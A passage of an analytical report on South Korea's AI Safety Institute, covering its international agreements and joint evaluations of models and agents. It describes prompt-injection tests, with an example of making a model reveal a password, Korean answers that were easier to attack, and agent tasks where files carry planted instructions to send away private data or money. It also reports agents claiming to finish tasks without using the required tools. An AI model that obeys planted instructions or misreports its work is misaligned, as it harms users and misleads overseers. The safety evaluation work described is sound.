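South Korea reached agreements with leading developers about eight months later. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reported that the institute and OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to work on evaluation methods that take account of Korean language and society. An agreement with Anthropic on evaluating models and agents came the same month, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*. Even then, Kim counted access to models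 before release among the problems he had to solve.

The last event of the year was a meeting of the international network in San Diego in December. The United States had chaired the network at its launch, but after the Paris summit in February 2025 the network had no settled chair until July, according to slides by Korea AISI. Kim told MLex in October that Britain would take over leadership and co-host the San Diego meeting.

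Kim also said that cooperation among the ten members remained strong despite the changes in American policy. As the head of one of the institutes, he had an obvious reason to say so, and the months without a settled chair suggest that the change of administration in Washington had caused some difficulty. Still, a complete American withdrawal looks unlikely, since the meeting was held in San Diego. It is unclear what the Korean institute contributed there.

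### Security risks and the promised national plan

In the same interview, published on 22 October 2025, Kim said the institutes were moving away from work on theoretical threats posed by the underlying models and towards security risks such as malicious use, according to Yoo.

The institute's own activities fit this description well. It had spent four days in Livermore on weapons risks and was about to propose work on national security to IST. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* also tasks it with assessing how AI makes national infrastructure vulnerable. The forecast reports are more ambiguous. The weighted degree of "security" fell from 28 in August to 16 in November, and the word dropped out of the top 20 for betweenness. But "terror", "weapon" and "cyber security" all entered the top 20 for eigenvector centrality, so the articles may simply have become more specific about the dangers.

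Kim's distinction is also less sharp than it sounds, because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen examines both the model and a malicious use of it. The shift probably affected which dangers the institutes tested first more than which methods they needed.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, visited the institute on 23 October, the day after the interview appeared. He watched demonstrations of deepfake detection and of a safety evaluation for AI agents, and met 15 experts from companies, universities and research bodies. The visit had two sessions, one on the technology and one on a national plan for AI safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute*.

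Bae gave the work a more domestic purpose than Kim had. He spoke of AI that the public could use with confidence, at a time when crimes involving deepfakes were increasing in South Korea. A government can justify a safety institute to voters more easily with deepfakes than with nuclear or biological threats, and deepfake detection was already one of the institute's main projects. Having to cover both kinds of threat could overstretch a small staff, because detecting deepfakes requires skills in image, video and sound analysis that are of little help in judging whether a chatbot's advice on chemistry is dangerous.

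The visit, the larger budget for 2026 and the later agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that the new government intended to keep an institute Yoon had founded. Bae also promised that the ministry would complete a "National AI Safety Ecosystem Comprehensive Plan" with other ministries before the end of 2025, so that safety would become part of every industry and daily life.

There is no sign that the government adopted this plan by the deadline, but it did finish a much broader one. The National AI Strategy Committee, which began work on 8 September 2025, drafted an AI action plan by November after about a hundred meetings and completed it in February 2026. According to Lee, the final version contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. The summary in the committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) arranges the work under 12 headings, including computing infrastructure, talent,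 regulatory reform, culture and defence. Safety is not one of them, although some safety measures could come under regulatory reform or international cooperation. In October 2026, a year after Bae's visit, the ministry again promised to announce safety measures by December.

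## Model testing: from confidential results to the first published score

In the January 2025 interview, Kim said the institute would test a range of AI services but keep the results confidential. The Asia Business Daily reported no explicit reason, but in the same passage Kim noted that institutions used different criteria and tools, and called international standardisation an important future task. A published score would mean little if another institute could test the same model and get a different result.

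The international network had just seen this happen in its first joint test.

### The pilot test of 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model invents answers. MMMLU compares performance in 14 languages.

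On GSM8K, Singapore's team measured 89.9 per cent, Britain's 94.8 and the American team 96.4. The three teams then compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. On SQuAD2.0, where the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. Only the American team ran the multilingual benchmark, on which the model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

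These results support Kim's caution, since prompts and settings alone could change a score by several points. But they are a weak argument for secrecy, because an institute can publish its settings along with its scores, as the network did here.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each member did in the three joint tests and records no role for the Korean institute in the pilot. The institute could hardly have had one, because the network published the results a week before the institute opened.

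### Why a model can be less safe in Korean

The institute joined the second test. Kim said the British, Japanese, Singaporean and Korean institutes were examining models from Google and the French company Mistral AI, according to *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* (Yoo, 21 January 2025). The network released a summary on 10 February, the first day of the Paris summit, with Singapore, Japan and Britain as lead authors (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

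The models were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the main part of the test, which had four steps:

1. The institutes took 699 English prompts and translated all or some of them into nine other languages, including Korean. Native speakers checked the translations.
2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models in all ten languages.
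3. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
4. Staff at the institutes judged the same answers in their own languages. Where they disagreed with the AI judge, the human verdict counted.

Of the 699 prompts, 400 came from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 48, on private and sensitive information, came from the Japanese data set AnswerCarefully. The other 251 were prompt injections from Meta's CyberSecEval. A prompt injection is an instruction designed to make a model ignore its rules, for example by revealing a password.

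On average, reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in the other languages than in English. Both models were weakest at resisting prompt injections, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave an acceptable response only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

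The Korean institute reviewed the Korean answers and wrote the analysis of them. It also translated benchmarks for a separate cybersecurity part led by Britain. Adan and colleagues found no record of the institute running a model in this round.

Its analysis contains the clearest evidence from 2025 that a model's safety can depend on language. The staff compared how the models responded to the same injection in Korean and in English. In 127 cases the attack worked in only one of the languages, Korean in 98 and English in 29. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the models were equally vulnerable in both languages. Assuming that the 127 cases cover both models and all 251 injections, attacks succeeded about 14 percentage points more often in Korean.

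The staff separately counted another 19 cases in which the difference came from the judging. In one, the question was whether "4ever" matched the password-like phrase "F0r3v3r".

The English and Korean answers to one of the copyright prompts differed in content. The prompt asked whether hidden tokens (pieces of text) in a harmless command could make a system ignore copyright restrictions. The English answer called this unlikely and suggested legal ways to obtain material. The Korean answer said it might be possible, named the technique as prompt injection and only then warned of the legal consequences. The example is mild because the Korean answer gave no working instructions, but it did confirm that the idea could work.

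Vij and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including unequal amounts of training data, differences in how models process prompts, and features of the languages. A model trained on fewer attacks in Korean may fail to detect one, even if it can interpret the words. Translation can also change the request. In the Malay part of the test, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds more innocent.

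The test cannot separate these causes. One of the two models officially supported Korean and the other listed only English, but Vij and colleagues anonymized the results, so readers cannot tell whether the model that was more vulnerable in Korean was the one without official Korean support.

The human verdicts were not fully reliable either. The four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. They proposed replacing the choice between acceptable and unacceptable with a graded scale. The AI's output sometimes helped a reviewer to reconsider. If that output was the AI judge's verdict, the judge would have looked more accurate than it was. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 6.7 per cent of the Korean answers. In the next test, the organisers kept the AI verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet.

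### The 2025 test of AI agents

The third test, which dealt with AI agents, ran from April to July 2025, according to the plan in slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute. Kim later told ZDNet Korea that agents pose a particular danger because a task one person gives an agent can harm people who do not use AI. Kim wanted a human to approve any step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money.

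Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore's part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send away private data or money. Other tasks could go wrong without an attacker. In one, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained sensitive information such as a password.

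The larger of the two models passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent, both far below the figures in the second test. Seah and colleagues see this as a sign that agents are harder to keep safe, although they warn that the models and tasks were different. The scoring also explains part of the drop, because an agent could fail a task by refusing an innocent request or being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed in execution.

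The gap between languages was also less regular than before. English came out slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger model.

The Korean institute did considerably more this time. It translated tasks, reviewed the Korean results, checked Singapore's review of the English results, and helped analyse records from the cybersecurity tests. It also ran models in two experiments of its own.

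The first experiment tested whether safety varies with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The staff tested the larger model five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in safety. Other testers therefore have one less setting to worry about, at least with this model and these tasks.

The other experiment compared six models that anyone can download, including small and large versions of two of them. The larger version did better in three of the four direct comparisons, but in the fraud test the large version of one model passed less often than the small one. Seah and colleagues suggest that the AI judges may have made mistakes, or that a more capable agent may carry out more of a harmful task and refuse less often.

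The institute used AI judges for both experiments, so judging errors are a serious possibility. In the main test, the same two judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and they were usually too lenient. The experiment included only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that size makes agents safer.

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a joint test does not give an institute authority over it. In each round, the institutes that led the test also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. By this standard, the Korean institute made real progress within eight months, moving from reviewing others' results to running its own variations. But it had not led a joint test, and its experiments relied on tasks and judges that the group had chosen.

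### The evaluation of Kakao's Kanana

On 29 December 2025, the science ministry announced the results of the institute's first published evaluation of a named commercial model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. Kakao is one of the companies in the institute's consortium. The institute worked on the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body.

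Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The evaluators used Korean tools, and the ministry wanted to show that South Korea could test advanced AI with its own methods. MLex's summary gives the order of the models but not their scores, the test questions, the risk categories or the scoring method.

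The questions in the December evaluation may have come from AssurAI, a Korean-language safety benchmark that TTA, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and Kakao developed in November 2025. Edaily reported that Kakao later used AssurAI to test two small models from the next Kanana generation, which beat Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen overall. No one has confirmed that the December evaluation used AssurAI, but if it did, Kakao helped build the test for its own model.

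The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of models. Mistral 0.3 and Llama 3.1 came out in May and July 2024, about a year and a half before the ministry announced the results. Kanana was safer on these questions than two well-known models that Korean developers could have downloaded instead, but the results don't show how it compared with the best models of December 2025. Kanana could also have beaten two weak models and still have given many harmful answers.

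The language of the questions could also have affected the result. The second joint test suggests that a model built by a Korean company had an advantage over foreign models if the questions were in Korean. The comparison would still be fair to Korean users, who need a model that is safe in their own language, but the result would be a poor guide to Kanana's safety in English.

A model can also get a high safety score by refusing too many requests. The joint test of agents dealt with this by counting the refusal of a harmless request as a failure. It is unclear whether the Kanana evaluation did the same.

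### The list of 42 models

In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and what the institute had tested them for, but gave no results, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026).

It is unclear how many of the 42 tests took place in 2025. At an even pace, the institute would have tested about 31 models that year. The real number may well be lower, since the institute was still hiring and developing its methods in early 2025. The total is also a poor measure of the work involved, because a test can range from an automatic run of a few hundred questions to weeks of attempts to break a model's safeguards.

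ZDNet Korea reported that some people had begun to doubt the institute's record and role, largely because of its caution about publishing results. According to the newspaper, the industry's explanation for that caution was that published scores would have exposed differences between models from global technology companies and Korean ones, including those in the science ministry's programme to develop Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build other products). This is an outside interpretation, and Kim had mentioned only standards and tools in January 2025. But it is consistent with the ministry's position, since it both promotes the industry and oversees the institute, and the one evaluation it published was favourable to a Korean company.

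The policy changed on 15 June 2026, when the institute released a detailed report on a joint test with Singapore that grew out of the 2025 test of agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, and five kinds of data leak. Some agents did the work well but handled the data unsafely, and some claimed to have finished a task without using the necessary tools. ZDNet Korea called it in effect the institute's first report with detailed figures, although it identifies the models only by letter.

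Kim then promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company concerned refused, and added that the institute might leave out some models' names, for instance at a company's request.

This is a clear improvement on the confidentiality of 2025, but the exception is large. A company has the strongest reason to refuse when its model does badly, so the published results could make the tested models look safer than they are. Anonymous results help researchers improve their methods, but a hospital or bank can't use them to choose a model. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing how many companies refused.

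### Testing before release

In August 2026 the science ministry confirmed that none of the 42 evaluations had taken place before the model's release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive a model before release. The ministry did not say whether it would introduce a system like the American one.

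The ministry defended its record by saying that governments rarely published evaluations of commercial models, that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that several other countries had never done so. But the same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model that the British institute had received before release, so the ministry's count looks too low unless it used a narrow definition. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

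Kim seemed to contradict the ministry in November 2026, telling ZDNet Korea that the institute had developed the ability over two years to examine risks before AI goes into service. Kim cited the safety evaluation for the ministry's foundation model programme and assessments made before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI.

The two statements are probably both true, because they refer to different stages of testing. The ministry meant tests of unreleased models, particularly of their hacking ability. Kim meant checks before an organisation uses AI in its own work or services, and the underlying model may already have been public for months. The ministry's statement may also not cover later work, since its total of 42 matches the list that ended in April. The foundation model programme is harder to place because it is unclear whether the institute saw any of those models before their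 release.

A check before the National Assembly adopts a chatbot can reveal that it leaks documents, and the Assembly can then fix the problem or choose another product. But if the model is already public, the same check comes too late to stop criminals from using a dangerous ability in it, and if the developer has let people download the model, nobody can recall the copies.

Other governments had gone further by then, mostly through agreements with companies. Money Today listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as participants in pre-release evaluations by the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At a White House meeting in August, officials and executives discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most capable closed models before release. The proposal might exempt models that anyone can download.

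In Kim's view, the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to launch a model or restrict its dangerous functions. Kim did not ask for the power to approve or stop a release, and acknowledged that developers also decide whether the institute can test a model before its release.
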